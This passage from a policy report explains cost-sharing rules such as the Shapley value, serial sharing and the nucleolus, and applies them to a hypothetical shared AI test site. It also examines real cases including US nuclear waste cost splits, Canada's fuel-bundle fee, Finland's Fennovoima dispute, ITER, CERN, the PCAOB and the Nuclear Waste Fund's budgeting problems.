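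The TVA had made seven such allocations by 1950, according to the chapter *Tennessee Valley Authority Program* in the President's Water Resources Policy Commission's *Ten Rivers in America's Future* (1950). The last covered 16 dams that had cost $563 million by June 1945, of which $346 million was joint cost. The TVA estimated what separate systems of dams for navigation, flood control and power would each have cost, then subtracted what it had spent directly on each purpose. Navigation accounted for 30.16% of the total remainder, flood control for 29.53% and power for 40.31%. The TVA rounded these shares and divided the joint cost 30/30/40. The later rule subtracted separable costs instead of direct costs.

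Economists at the time were asking whether such a division was fair. Young quotes Joseph Ransmeier, who wrote in 1942 that no purpose, or combination of purposes, should be charged more than a separate project for it would cost. This condition defines what game theory calls the core, and Ransmeier stated it two years before the publication of the book that founded the field. *Game theory and the Tennessee Valley Authority* (Heaney and Straffin, 1981) later connected the work on cost division with game theory.

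The choice of rule matters more when the joint cost is a larger share of the total. The TVA engineer's paper *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943) argued that even a large change in the division of common costs has a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total. In the invented example, dividing the joint cost equally would give bills of 40, 30 and 20, and no bill would change by more than 4. But at an AI test site, where nearly all the cost is fixed, the separable costs would be tiny and the formula for the joint cost would determine nearly the whole bill.

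### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed another rule in 1953. Each developer pays the amount it would add to the cost by joining, averaged over every possible order in which the developers could join. Using a single arbitrary order would be unfair because early arrivals would pay much more than late ones.

| Order of joining | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 10 |
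| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 30 | 50 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 45 | 20 | 25 |
| C, B, A | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| Average | 42.5 | 32.5 | 15 |

In the fifth row, for example, C arrives first and pays 25. A then raises the cost to 70 and pays 45, and B raises it to 90 and pays 20. The averages are within 1 of the bills under the separable costs and remaining benefits method, and they also lie in the core.

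With many users the number of orders becomes enormous, but some facilities allow a shortcut. A large aircraft needs a longer runway than a small one, and a runway long enough for the large one also serves the small one. Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that a rule already proposed for landing charges gives exactly the Shapley value in this case. Under this rule, all landings share the cost of the first stretch of runway equally, those that need the next stretch share its cost equally, and so on.

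Littlechild and Thompson (1977) applied the method to Birmingham Airport in England for 1968–69. A runway for the smallest airliner, the Fokker Friendship, would have cost about £65,900 a year. Divided equally among some 13,600 landings, that gave a charge of £4.86 each. The full runway cost £117,700. Only 22 landings, all by Boeing 707s, needed the last stretch, and each would have paid £162.24.

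A secure test site could have a similar cost structure. Every developer might need guarded rooms and vetted staff, while only those bringing the most dangerous models need protection against a foreign intelligence service. The runway rule would divide the cost of the basic protection among all developers and the cost of the extra protection among those that need it.

Even for a runway, though, "equal treatment" has several meanings. *Cost allocation and airport problems* (Thomson 2014) surveys about a dozen rules. In one of its examples, four airlines need runways costing 2, 3, 6 and 7. The smallest airline pays 0.5 if the cost of each stretch is split equally among the airlines that need it, 1.5 if the airlines' payments are as equal as the core allows, and nothing if their savings from sharing are made as equal as possible without paying any airline to take part. All three divisions are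 in the core.

### Serial cost sharing

The rules so far treat each user as either taking part or not, but users often want different amounts of the same service. Suppose a test site has a fixed cost of 20 and each day of testing costs another 0.7. A wants 60 days, B wants 30 and C wants 10, so the total cost is 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 90.

Charging in proportion to use costs each developer 0.9 a day, so A pays 54, B pays 27 and C pays 9.

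Moulin and Shenker (1992), in *Serial Cost Sharing*, start from the smallest user instead:

- If all three wanted only 10 days, as C does, 30 days would cost 20 + 21 = 41. C pays a third of this, or 13.67.
- If A and B both wanted 30 days, the total would be 70 days and the cost would rise by 28. A and B split the increase, so B pays 13.67 + 14 = 27.67.
- A alone wants the last 30 days, which cost 21. A pays 27.67 + 21 = 48.67.

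In this example serial sharing works like a membership fee. Each developer pays a third of the fixed cost, 6.67, plus 0.7 for every day it uses. (The Shapley value gives the same bills here.)

The rule is attractive because nobody's bill depends on how much larger users want. If A doubled its testing to 120 days, C would still pay 13.67. This matters most when the site is crowded and each extra day costs more than the last, because charging by use would then pass part of A's extra cost to C. When the fixed cost is large, however, C misses a saving under serial sharing. Under proportional charging, A's expansion would spread the fixed cost over more days and cut C's bill from 9 to 8.25.

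Proportional charging also discourages testing. An eleventh day would add about 0.88 to C's bill but only 0.7 to the site's costs, whereas under serial sharing it would add 0.7 to both. The drawback of serial sharing is its membership fee. If ten days of testing are worth 12 to C, it will join at the proportional price of 9 but not at the serial price of 13.67, even though serving it would add only 7 to the total cost. If C stays away, it might release its model untested.

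Moulin and Shenker (1992) proved that serial cost sharing leads users with ordinary preferences to a single set of demands, which no group of them can gain by changing together. But they assumed that each extra unit of output costs more than the last. Their proof does not cover a test site with a high fixed cost, because its average cost falls as use increases.

### What each rule guarantees

Theorists compare rules by the properties a fair rule should have, which they call axioms. The list usually includes staying in the core. Others are that a cost overrun should never reduce anyone's bill and that a user who adds nothing to the cost of any group should pay nothing.

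Another rule, the nucleolus, divides the cost so that the group that saves least by staying saves as much as possible, then does the same for the group that saves next least, and so on. In the first example, A, B and C pay 41.25, 31.25 and 17.5. C saves 7.5 compared with going alone, and A and B together save 7.5 compared with leaving C out.

| Rule | Bills for A, B, C | In the core whenever one exists | Overrun never lowers a bill | No added cost, no charge |
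|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 30, 30, 30 | No | Yes | No |
| By revenue | 54, 31.5, 4.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Separable costs and remaining benefits | 42, 32, 16 | No | No | Yes |
| Shapley value | 42.5, 32.5, 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nucleolus | 41.25, 31.25, 17.5 | Yes | No | Yes |

Young illustrates the surprising "no" for separable costs under overruns with figures adapted from the TVA. In his example, if a total cost of $515 million rises by another $3 million, power's bill falls by $169,000. The overrun raises each purpose's separable cost by the full $3 million, or $9 million in all, so $6 million comes off the joint cost, of which power had been paying almost two-thirds. A manager whose bill falls when the project goes over budget has little reason to keep costs down.

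The Shapley value avoids this and has other properties that accountants like. Young shows that it is the only rule under which a user's bill never rises when the cost that user adds to each group stays the same or falls. It also gives the same result whether the partners divide the whole bill at once or divide construction, staff and electricity separately. Shapley proved that no other rule does this while treating identical users alike and charging nothing to a user who adds no cost.

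Charging by use also allows the bill to be divided in parts. In *Average Cost Pricing versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1994) proved that it is the only rule based on demands that allows this and never lowers anyone's bill when the cost schedule rises. Serial sharing can lower a bill in that case. If 30 days of testing became more expensive but 70 and 100 days did not, C would pay more and B less.

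No rule can have every property on the list. Young proved that with five or more users, any rule that always stays in the core will in some cases lower a user's bill when the cost of a group that includes that user rises.

In *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982) tested the rules on a real project in southern Sweden. They looked at 18 municipalities that could share a water supply and combined them into six groups. A joint system would cost 83.8 million kronor. Because Malmö had many people, dividing this cost by population would have charged its group 34.2 million, although the group could use cheap water nearby to supply itself for 20.8 million.

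The more sophisticated rules also had problems. Three neighbouring groups could have supplied themselves for 27.26 million kronor. Separable costs and remaining benefits would have charged them 29.80 million, because that rule counts what single users add to the cost but not what pairs or larger groups add. The Shapley value would have overcharged them by 0.43 million. The nucleolus stayed in the core, but when the researchers added an overrun of 4 million, one group's bill went down.

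Young and colleagues concluded that the separable costs, remaining benefits method may be one of the worst, and favoured a variant of the nucleolus that divides an overrun in proportion to each user's savings. By 1985 Young was recommending the Shapley value where its result is sure to be in the core, and the ordinary nucleolus for one-off divisions where that is not assured. For a test site that has to rebuild its tests every year, it probably matters more that the Shapley value handles changing costs well.

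### When the core is empty

Sometimes every possible division gives somebody a reason to leave. In Young's example, any one of three users can build alone for 6, any two can build together for 7, and all three can build together for 11. To keep every pair from leaving, no two users may pay more than 7 between them. The payments of the three possible pairs then add up to at most 21. That sum counts each user twice, so the three users together pay at most 10.5, which is less than the facility's cost of 11. A facility shared by all three is still the cheapest way to serve everyone, since one for a pair and another for the third user would cost 13.

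The problem arises because the third user adds 4 to the cost while the second adds only 1. This could happen at a test site if two developers fit in one building and a third needs another. Shapley proved that if the cost of adding a user never rises as the group grows, the core is not empty and contains the Shapley value. The first example meets this condition. Adding A costs 60 when the site is empty, 45 when C is there, and 30 when B is there.

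Overruns can also empty a core. If the cost of the shared site for A, B and C rose from 90 to 105 while the alternatives stayed the same, only one division would keep all three partners in: 45, 35 and 25. The Shapley value would add 5 to each bill, giving 47.5, 37.5 and 20. A and B would then pay 85 together, when they could build their own site for 80. In practice, a contract or a law can keep the group together at that point, and the cheaper alternatives are mostly gone once construction is under way.

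### Who gains by misreporting

A developer has an incentive to understate its stand-alone cost. If A reports 50 when its true cost is 60, it shifts 3.33 of the joint cost to B and C under the Shapley value, 2.77 under separable costs and remaining benefits, and 1.25 under the nucleolus.

Charges based on revenue give a company a reason to book its revenue in a subsidiary. Days of testing are easier to measure, but under serial sharing, customers can sometimes pay less by merging on paper. If B and C registered as one customer wanting 40 days, their combined bill would drop from 41.33 to 38. If charges were proportional to use, registering together would not change their combined bill.

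Finding out what the facility is worth to each user is harder still. A rule based on the values users report should be truthful, so that nobody gains by lying. It should also be efficient, serving the set of users for which total value exceeds total cost by the most, and it should balance the budget, so that payments exactly cover the cost. Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, credit Green, Kohlberg and Laffont with proving in 1976 that no rule can always meet all three conditions.

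To see the conflict, suppose access to the shared site is worth 42 to A, 42 to B and 24 to C. The total value of 108 exceeds the site's cost of 90, so they should build it.

A rule that balances the budget and gives developers no reason to lie about what a site is worth to them could offer each its Shapley share, let anyone refuse, and recalculate for those who stay. A refuses because its share is 42.5 and the site is worth 42 to it. B and C would then need a site costing 60, and B's share of that is 42.5, so B refuses too. C would have to pay 25 alone for a site worth 24 to it, so it also refuses. Nobody builds anything, and the group loses a benefit of 18.

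A rule that encourages truthful reporting and leads to an efficient decision charges each developer for the burden its presence places on the others. Without B, A and C would not build, since the site is worth 66 to them and would cost 70. With B, the site costs 90, which is 24 more than its value to A and C, so B pays 24. By the same reasoning, A pays 30 and C pays 10. The three developers build, but their payments total only 64, so someone else must cover the remaining 26.

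For the costs in this example, Moulin and Shenker's formulas show that the shortfall can be at most 30 and the benefit lost under the Shapley rule at most 20. They prefer rules that balance the budget, and among those they study, the Shapley rule has the smallest worst-case loss. They also found that users can manipulate the efficient rule by acting together. If A claimed to value the site at 60, A's bill would stay at 30 and B's would fall from 24 to 20, at the expense of whoever covers the shortfall.

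That outsider would most likely be a government, which gives supporters of tax funding another argument. Some public money may be needed to keep small users in without giving them a reason to lie about how much they value the site. A government could also compel everyone to join. It would then no longer need to know what the site is worth to each developer, but it would still have to decide how much each one pays.

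### The costs nobody knows

Most of these formulas depend on the cost of facilities that nobody will build. For example, the TVA had to design hypothetical dams. In the Swedish project, 18 municipalities could have formed 262,143 groups, and the researchers made the problem manageable only by combining the municipalities into six units. Okada, writing about Japan's Sameura Dam in Young's book, describes the many ad hoc assumptions engineers needed to apply the textbook rule.

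The cost of each developer building its own site would be even harder to estimate for AI testing. Nobody has long experience of what a secure site costs, the developers hold most of the information, and each gains if the others believe it could build alone cheaply. An independent engineer could audit the estimates, but would have only plans to check because the sites wouldn't exist.

The core also assumes that a developer acting alone would build its own site. If C can leave and do no testing, leaving costs it nothing, so it will not voluntarily stay at any positive charge. If the law accepts results from only one facility, C cannot leave. For such cases, Thomson argues that the option of leaving remains a useful standard of fairness even where nobody can take it. That seems right, but the core then no longer predicts whether the group will stay together.

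The theory also cannot be used to decide who counts as a user. The Shapley value gives different cost shares depending on whether each company or each model is treated as a user.

The Swedish municipalities divided their costs by population. This did not surprise Young and colleagues, since population figures are harder to dispute than forecasts of water demand. By the time of their study, though, costs had risen sharply, demand had grown more slowly than expected, and the municipalities were questioning the population rule too.

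## How real facilities have divided their costs

Like the Swedish municipalities, companies and governments that share a costly facility usually prefer a simple rule. They divide the bill by something they can count or look up, such as packages of waste, bundles of fuel, national income or share prices. Most payers have gone along with these rules, though the law gave some of them no choice.

### Civil and military waste in the United States

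The Nuclear Waste Policy Act let the president decide whether highly radioactive waste from making nuclear weapons should share a repository with spent fuel from power plants. In 1985 the Secretary of Energy estimated that separate repositories would cost an extra $1.5 billion and found no other strong reason to prefer either course. President Reagan chose a shared repository that April. The Department of Energy (DOE) then had to divide the cost between the power companies and the taxpayers who fund the weapons programme, and the act gave it no formula.

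The department ran both the weapons programme and the waste programme, so it was in effect deciding how much it would be charged. Several commenters wanted an independent contractor to work out the method. The department refused, saying this would cause a long delay.

The Department of Energy's *Civilian Radioactive Waste Management; Calculating Nuclear Waste Fund Disposal Fees* (1987) explains why officials turned down two of the three methods they considered for setting the weapons programme's share. One was to charge the programme the power companies' rate, a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, on the electricity equivalent of its reactors' output. Officials expected this to raise too little. The other was to divide the total in proportion to what separate civil and military programmes would have cost. They rejected this because nobody was going to build separate repositories, and because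 they thought it might overcharge whichever side had less waste.

They chose instead to trace each cost, as far as possible, to the waste that caused it:

- A cost that only one side causes goes to that side. The weapons programme pays to transport its own waste, for example.
- Some shared costs vary with the amount of waste. The two sides divide these by the number of packages or by the area each needs underground.
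- The two sides divide the remaining costs, such as most of the search for a site, in the same proportions as the costs already assigned.

GAO's *DOE's Method for Assigning Defense Waste Disposal Costs Complies With NWPA* (1989) gives a worked example for the first of two planned repositories, in 1986 dollars.

| Type of cost | Total ($ million) | Military share | Military bill ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
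| Traceable to one side | 699 | 28.6% | 200 |
| Divided by packages | 1,364 | 25.8% | 352 |
| Divided by area | 1,785 | 19.2% | 343 |
| All assigned costs | 3,847 | 23.3% | 895 |
| Remaining costs | 1,624 | 23.3% | 378 |

For the whole programme, including transport and a surface store that only the power companies would use, the military share came to $5.7 billion out of $29.5 billion, or 19%. In the department's other sample cases, it was as low as 14.4%.

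The weapons programme's share depended heavily on the measure used. In the same example, it had about 9% of the waste by tonnage of uranium, but 19% of the area and 26% of the packages. A rule based on only one of these measures would have been simpler, but the two sides would have argued over which one to use.

The power companies and their state regulators accepted the method except for how it divided the remaining costs, which made up $16.9 billion of the $29.5 billion. They argued that sharing meant building two repositories instead of three (two civil and one military), so the weapons programme should pay a third of these costs. That would have raised its part of them from $3.7 billion to about $5.6 billion. GAO sided with the department. It also pointed out that Congress had restricted the work to a single site in December 1987, and that with one civil repository instead of two, the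 companies' reasoning would charge the weapons programme half of these costs, even though it had far less waste.

Thirty-one power companies challenged the method in court in October 1987. The judges declined to rule on it until the department had used it to assess the companies' fees. The companies kept paying the levy, as the law required, so their payment doesn't show that they accepted the split.

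It is hard to tell whether the split was in the core. With only two users, the core is a range as wide as the saving from sharing, which the Secretary had put at $1.5 billion. The two proposals were about $1.9 billion apart, so if that was the whole saving, at most one of them could have been in the core. But the estimate covered construction, operation and decommissioning, and apparently not a second search for a site, so the true range was probably wider. Finding its endpoints would require the cost of a purely military repository, the kind of hypothetical figure the department did not want to use.

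The method also shares a fault with the rule based on separable costs and remaining benefits, because a cost overrun can lower one party's bill. Suppose the costs caused only by spent fuel at the first repository rise by $400 million. The power companies' share of the assigned costs rises, which raises their share of the remaining costs, so the military bill falls by about $36 million.

### Arrears, then a credit

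By the end of fiscal 1986 the power companies had paid more than $2.6 billion into the fund. The weapons programme had paid nothing by September 1989, when it owed about $483 million including interest, according to GAO (1990). The department had not recorded the debt in its accounts. Congress had to appropriate the money, and the payments competed for funding with the clean-up of the weapons plants.

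The military side's debt reached $1.36 billion by September 2001, according to the *Fiscal Year 2001 Annual Report to Congress* from the department's waste office, OCRWM. Ten years later the debt was gone. By 2012 the military side had overpaid by $629 million, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy's Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2012 Financial Statements* (2012).

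Part of the explanation is that Congress had started to pay. According to *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act* (Cawley, 2009), it had appropriated about $3.7 billion for military waste since 1993. The department had also changed its estimate of the military share, from 27% in 2001 to about a fifth in 2008. The 1987 method applies a new percentage to past as well as future spending. By 2012 the programme had spent $11.4 billion. At 27%, the military part would have been about $3.1 billion, but the auditors put it at $2.4 billion. The difference is roughly the size of the credit, so the overpayment seems to have come mostly from the revised percentage.

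By September 2025 the weapons programme had paid $3.77 billion and the power companies $21.79 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. The weapons programme's payments make up about 15% of contributions but equal about a third of the $11.5 billion spent so far. It started paying late and has paid for little more than work already done, while the power companies paid decades ahead for a service they have not received.

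In 2015 President Obama accepted a recommendation to build a separate repository, mainly for military waste, partly on the grounds that it would be more cost-efficient. This reversed the reasoning of 1985. GAO's *Nuclear Waste* (2017) found the Department of Energy's cost-benefit analysis unreliable because it left out billions of dollars in costs. The department largely disagreed but said it had "not irrevocably committed" to the project, according to the trade newsletter Weapons Complex Monitor.

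The plan did not change the formula. A year later the auditors were still applying the 1987 method, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General (2016), and the military's estimated cost had risen by only $8 million since 2012 because work on Yucca Mountain had stopped. Withdrawing the military's waste would have been awkward. The 1987 notice ties the military's final share to the waste it actually puts in the repository, with later charges or rebates to correct earlier payments. On a literal reading, a weapons programme that sent no waste would owe nothing and could ask for its money back, leaving the power companies to cover the cost of a site planned for both.

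### Canada's charge per bundle

Canada has a much simpler rule. Its reactors use a standard type of fuel bundle, and Ontario Power Generation, New Brunswick Power, Hydro-Québec and the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited pay for a future repository according to how many bundles each owns and continues to produce. The payments cover the repository's fixed costs plus a variable cost for each bundle, according to *Implementing Adaptive Phased Management 2024-28*, a plan from the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which will build the repository. The federal natural resources minister approved the formula in April 2009.

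The formula excludes costs that each owner can easily keep separate. Owners pay to store their own fuel at the reactors and to retrieve it from storage, according to NWMO's *Creating the future together*. The shared costs come to $11 billion (Canadian) for existing and future fuel, and the owners' trust funds held about $5.3 billion of that in December 2023.

If the owners also divide the fixed cost by bundles, the rule is almost certain to be in the core. Suppose the repository has a fixed cost of $6 billion and takes 5 million bundles at $1,000 each. (These figures are invented, apart from their $11 billion total.) Each bundle then costs $2,200. An owner with 4 million bundles pays $8.8 billion, instead of $10 billion for its own repository. An owner with 100,000 bundles pays $220 million instead of $6.1 billion. Any group of owners also saves by sharing, because a group that left would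 have to pay the whole fixed cost instead of part of it.

The charge also follows use closely. A witness told members of parliament that most of the fuel will come from Ontario Power Generation and very little from Atomic Energy of Canada (openparliament.ca). Bundles are difficult to hide or reclassify because nuclear inspectors already count them.

The weak point is the forecast of how many bundles the reactors will produce over their lifetimes. The fixed cost per bundle depends on this number, which nobody knows when the first deposits fall due. The organisation therefore re-estimates the costs every five years, according to other testimony on openparliament.ca.

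### Finland's third company

The Canadian owners were all already part of the arrangement when the minister approved their cost-sharing formula. In Finland, a new customer came forward after two others had spent decades preparing their repository.

Investors founded Fennovoima in 2007 to build a nuclear power plant at Pyhäjoki, in northern Finland. Parliament approved the project in 2010, on condition that Fennovoima produce a plan for its waste by mid-2016. Fennovoima could either reach an agreement with Posiva's owners or begin an environmental assessment for its own repository.

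Fennovoima wanted to join Posiva as a paying partner, and argued that one repository for the whole country made more sense than two. TVO and Fortum refused, saying they had designed Olkiluoto for their own fuel and that the suitable rock there was limited. As Posiva's only shareholders, they had no duty to admit anyone. Finnish law lets the authorities order waste producers to cooperate if this would improve safety or save a lot of money, but the government never did. A ministry working group reported in early 2013 without bringing the companies to an agreement.

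In theory, a fair entry price would lie between Fennovoima's separable cost, including the cost of any delay to the licence, and its stand-alone cost. This is only a loose guide, because the range was probably very wide, given how much of a repository's cost is fixed. At the bottom of the range, Fennovoima would have got thirty years of other companies' research for free, while at the top TVO and Fortum would have taken the whole saving from sharing the repository.

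In 2016 Fennovoima hired Posiva's consulting subsidiary and began an environmental assessment for a separate repository, with Eurajoki, the municipality that already hosts Olkiluoto, as one of two candidate locations. By then Fortum owned a small stake in Fennovoima, but this did not give Fennovoima access to Posiva's repository. The dispute ended for an unrelated reason when Fennovoima cancelled its reactor contract with the Russian state company Rosatom in May 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

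Canadian law addresses this problem in advance by requiring the Nuclear Waste Management Organization to serve other owners of used fuel without discrimination, at a fee that is reasonable in relation to its costs. With a similar clause in Finland, the rock at Olkiluoto would still have been limited, but the dispute would have been about engineering and price rather than ownership, and an outside expert could have helped to settle it.

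### Shares fixed by treaty

Governments that build a scientific facility together often set each member's share of the cost in a treaty. The seven members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, did so in 2006. Europe, the host, pays five-elevenths of the construction cost (about 45%), and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay one-eleventh each (about 9%). Europe's share is due to fall to 34% once ITER is running.

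These fractions have little to do with use, since every member has access to all the results. The core does not explain them well either, because a member that leaves does not have to build its own reactor and can read much of the science in journals. The United States left an earlier version of the project in the late 1990s and came back in 2003.

Members deliver about 90% of their contributions as equipment, because each wanted contracts for its own industry and a chance for its engineers to learn how to build the difficult parts. The agreement gives every component a fixed value in a special unit of account. A member that delivers a component receives that value as credit, whatever it spent. Each member therefore bears its own overruns and has a reason to keep costs down, but its real spending can differ a good deal from its official share.

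Payment in equipment made the project harder to manage. The central organisation in France was responsible for the design, but the members' own agencies held most of the contracts, so it could not instruct most manufacturers directly. A change that improved the reactor might raise one member's costs without earning that member extra credit, which gave it good reason to resist. Parts from different countries also had to fit together. The reactor's steel vessel consists of nine sectors, five from Europe and four from South Korea, which workers have to weld together with great precision. The first Korean sectors arrived with edges out of tolerance and needed lengthy repairs. In 2015 the members gave the director-general a reserve fund to pay for design changes, which restored some of the central control that cash contributions would have provided from the start.

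CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, collects cash from its members in proportion to their national income, averaged over several years so that one bad year does not distort the bill. Germany pays the most, about a fifth. National income is a poor guide to how many of a country's physicists use the laboratory, so the contributions are closer to a tax on ability to pay than to a charge for use. But the figures come from official statistics, and shares change automatically as economies grow or shrink.

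CERN's founding convention also requires countries that join later to make a special contribution towards equipment the laboratory has already paid for, which reduces what the other members owe. Such a rule would have left TVO and Fortum with less to lose from a newcomer, but would not have addressed their point about space.

### A fee based on market value

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. Most of its money comes from a support fee charged to the listed companies, not to the audit firms.

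The board sets its budget, which the SEC has to approve. It then divides most of the fee among listed companies in proportion to their average market value over the past year. As a hypothetical example, if the fee were $350 million and all the paying companies together were worth $50 trillion, a company worth $100 billion would pay $700,000. The smallest companies pay nothing. Investment funds pay a reduced rate, and stockbrokers pay a separate fee based on their capital.

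Market value is a poor measure of the work an inspection takes. An inspector may need longer to review the audit of a small company with chaotic accounts than that of a large, orderly one. The argument for charging by market value is that inspections protect investors, who have more at stake in a company with a higher market value. The core hardly limits the fee here, because a company can avoid paying only by leaving the stock market, and few would do that to save a fraction of a thousandth of a percent of their value.

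The rule is also easy to enforce, because an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue, and a listed company needs one. Unlike a repository operator, the board can therefore penalise non-payers without endangering bystanders.

### Why crude rules survive

Nearly all these cases use a simple measure, even where a more exact one was available, probably because fixed costs are so high. When building alone would cost many times more than sharing, the core is wide, and even a rough rule will usually produce a division inside it. The Swedish water project was an exception. An AI test site with high fixed costs would be more like the Canadian repository than the Swedish project, unless its largest users already had secure sites of their own.

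Most of the arrangements also provide for regular revision, but this has little effect if nobody has to act on it. The American waste act required the department to review the levy every year. The department skipped the reviews in 1988 and 1989 and never raised the rate, although inflation reduced its value. CERN and the PCAOB avoid this problem because they routinely recalculate each payer's share.

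Facilities differ most in how they handle overruns. The PCAOB can raise the next year's fee to cover a higher budget. ITER's members pay for overruns on their own components. In the United States, the weapons programme must make up any shortfall in its share, but a power company that has paid the levy on its fuel owes nothing more. GAO warned in 1990 that if civil costs outgrew the levy, the shortfall would fall on the companies whose reactors were still running, or on taxpayers. It recommended linking the levy to inflation, so that companies would pay more while most of their reactors were still open.

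Given how long these facilities last, agreements should include terms for newcomers more often than they do. Founders have little reason to write such terms when they don't expect anyone else to join. By the time a newcomer appears, the founders own the site and can charge almost any price for access, or refuse it. The number of frontier AI developers has changed a great deal in a few years, so the founders of a shared test site would probably face a newcomer much sooner than Posiva faced Fennovoima.

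## Keeping the money available for its purpose

Dividing the cost fairly is of little use if the money cannot be spent. The American Nuclear Waste Fund is one of the largest funds any country has collected for a shared facility, but almost nothing has been spent from it for more than a decade.

### What the power companies paid for

Under the 1982 act, no company could get or renew a reactor operating licence without signing a standard contract with the Department of Energy. Each company paid the levy of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour from April 1983, plus a one-time fee for fuel it had used before then. In return, the department was to start taking its spent fuel by the 1998 deadline. Some companies put off the one-time fee and have owed interest on it ever since. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund Summary as of December 31, 2025* lists about $2.8 billion still outstanding,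 almost half of it in Illinois.

The Department of Energy's account of the fund runs from 1983 to September 2025:

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Received from power companies | 21.8 |
| Interest and other revenue | 37.3 |
| Received for military waste | 3.8 |
| Spent | 11.5 |
| Left | 51.4 |

In fiscal 2025 the fund earned $1.9 billion and paid out about $14 million, less than three days' earnings. The Department of Energy requested $12.04 million from the fund in its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification*, the same as in the two previous years. The money is for guarding and maintaining the Yucca Mountain site, managing the investments, legal work and the annual audit.

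The bookkeeping is in fairly good order. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy Nuclear Waste Fund's Fiscal Year 2025 Financial Statement Audit* (2025) reports that the accounting firm KPMG gave the accounts a clean opinion but found one significant weakness, in the controls over who could use the financial computer systems.

### Why a full fund did not build a repository

Congress meant the fund to work like a prepaid account, but the act required an appropriation for every withdrawal. Later budget rules made those appropriations hard to get.

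When a power company paid its fee, the Treasury counted the money as federal income, which made that year's deficit look smaller. The Treasury spent whatever cash the programme did not use on the government's general expenses, and credited the fund with government bonds in return. From 1990 Congress capped the total it could appropriate in a year (the caps have lapsed and returned since). Spending from the fund counted towards the cap, but the fee income was in a different budget category, so it did not raise the cap.

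Suppose a congressional subcommittee may spend $30 billion (an invented figure), and reactor owners pay in $750 million. If the subcommittee gives the repository the full $750 million, it has $29.25 billion for everything else, just as if taxpayers were funding the repository. If it gives the repository only $250 million, it has another $500 million for other programmes, and the fee still reduces the deficit by $750 million. The subcommittee therefore gains by underfunding the repository, even though reactor owners have already paid for it.

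Those other programmes are popular. The yearly energy and water bill also funds the Army Corps of Engineers, the Bureau of Reclamation and the rest of the Energy Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development and Related Agencies Appropriations* (2026). The Corps dredges harbours and builds flood defences, and the bureau runs dams in the western states. Most members of Congress have such a project in their state or district, whereas the repository would not have helped anyone's voters for years. By the end of fiscal 2009, when the Yucca Mountain project was still active, the programme had spent about $7.3 billion from the fund, and $23.6 billion remained unspent.

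After halting Yucca Mountain, the Obama administration appointed the Blue Ribbon Commission, which issued its final report in January 2012. The commission wanted the fees to be set aside and available as Congress had originally intended, Power Magazine reported. It suggested that companies hand over only as much of the fee each year as Congress appropriated and put the rest in trust accounts outside the government. It also suggested letting fee income offset the programme's spending under the cap, as Congress does with the fees drug companies pay for reviews.

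In *Budget and Financial Management Improvements to the Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF)*, a background paper for the commission, Hezir (2011) looked for changes that officials could make themselves. The options included budgeting for several years at a time and separating capital spending from running costs. These would have made construction easier to plan, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

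The existing balance is a harder problem, because the Treasury spent that cash long ago. To redeem $51 billion of bonds, it would have to borrow from investors, raise taxes or cut other spending. The bonds are as safe as any other federal debt, but each dollar the programme spends from them adds to that year's deficit.

Keeping Congress in control of the fund has some merit. Power Magazine's *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices*, a 2026 commentary, warns that the Trump administration might use the fund for reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel for reuse. The department has invited states to host campuses that could combine reprocessing with waste disposal, and by September it had signed preliminary agreements with six. If officials could draw on the fund freely, opponents of such a plan would have one less chance to stop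 it. A narrow legal definition of what the fund may pay for would give similar protection without an annual vote.

### How the fee stopped

After the department abandoned Yucca Mountain, it had no plan whose cost it could estimate, so it could not properly review the fee each year. State utility regulators, acting for the customers who ultimately paid the fee, sued the department. The department estimated that the fund might end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus. The judges found this range useless and in November 2013 ordered the department to propose a fee of zero. Collection stopped in May 2014.

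Customers have since saved a little over $9 billion that they would have paid at the old rate. The ruling spared them from paying for a service nobody was preparing to provide. But reactors have kept producing waste, and if disposal turns out to be expensive, later customers or taxpayers will have to cover the shortfall.

### Taxpayers pay for the delay

As the 1998 deadline approached, the department argued that it owed the companies nothing until it had a repository. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Contract Liability Arising from the Nuclear Waste Policy Act (NWPA) of 1982* (2012). The contract excused "unavoidable" delays, but in 1997 the same court barred the department from using the lack of a repository to claim that its delay was unavoidable.

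In their lawsuits over storage costs, the companies have claimed partial breach of contract, which keeps the contract in force but lets them recover only what they have already spent. They therefore have to keep claiming for as long as the fuel stays where it is. A claim for total breach might have brought more money at once, but it would have ended the government's duty to take the fuel and put the companies' operating licences at risk. When a judge raised the possibility of voiding the contracts, more than 30 companies objected.

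The department tried to limit its losses by giving one company, Exelon, a discount on its fees in exchange for dropping its claims. Other companies challenged the deal, and in 2002 another appeals court struck it down. The judges reasoned that the fund was for permanent disposal, and that the department could not use its customers' money to pay for its own breach. The Treasury instead pays the damages from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court awards and settlements against the government.

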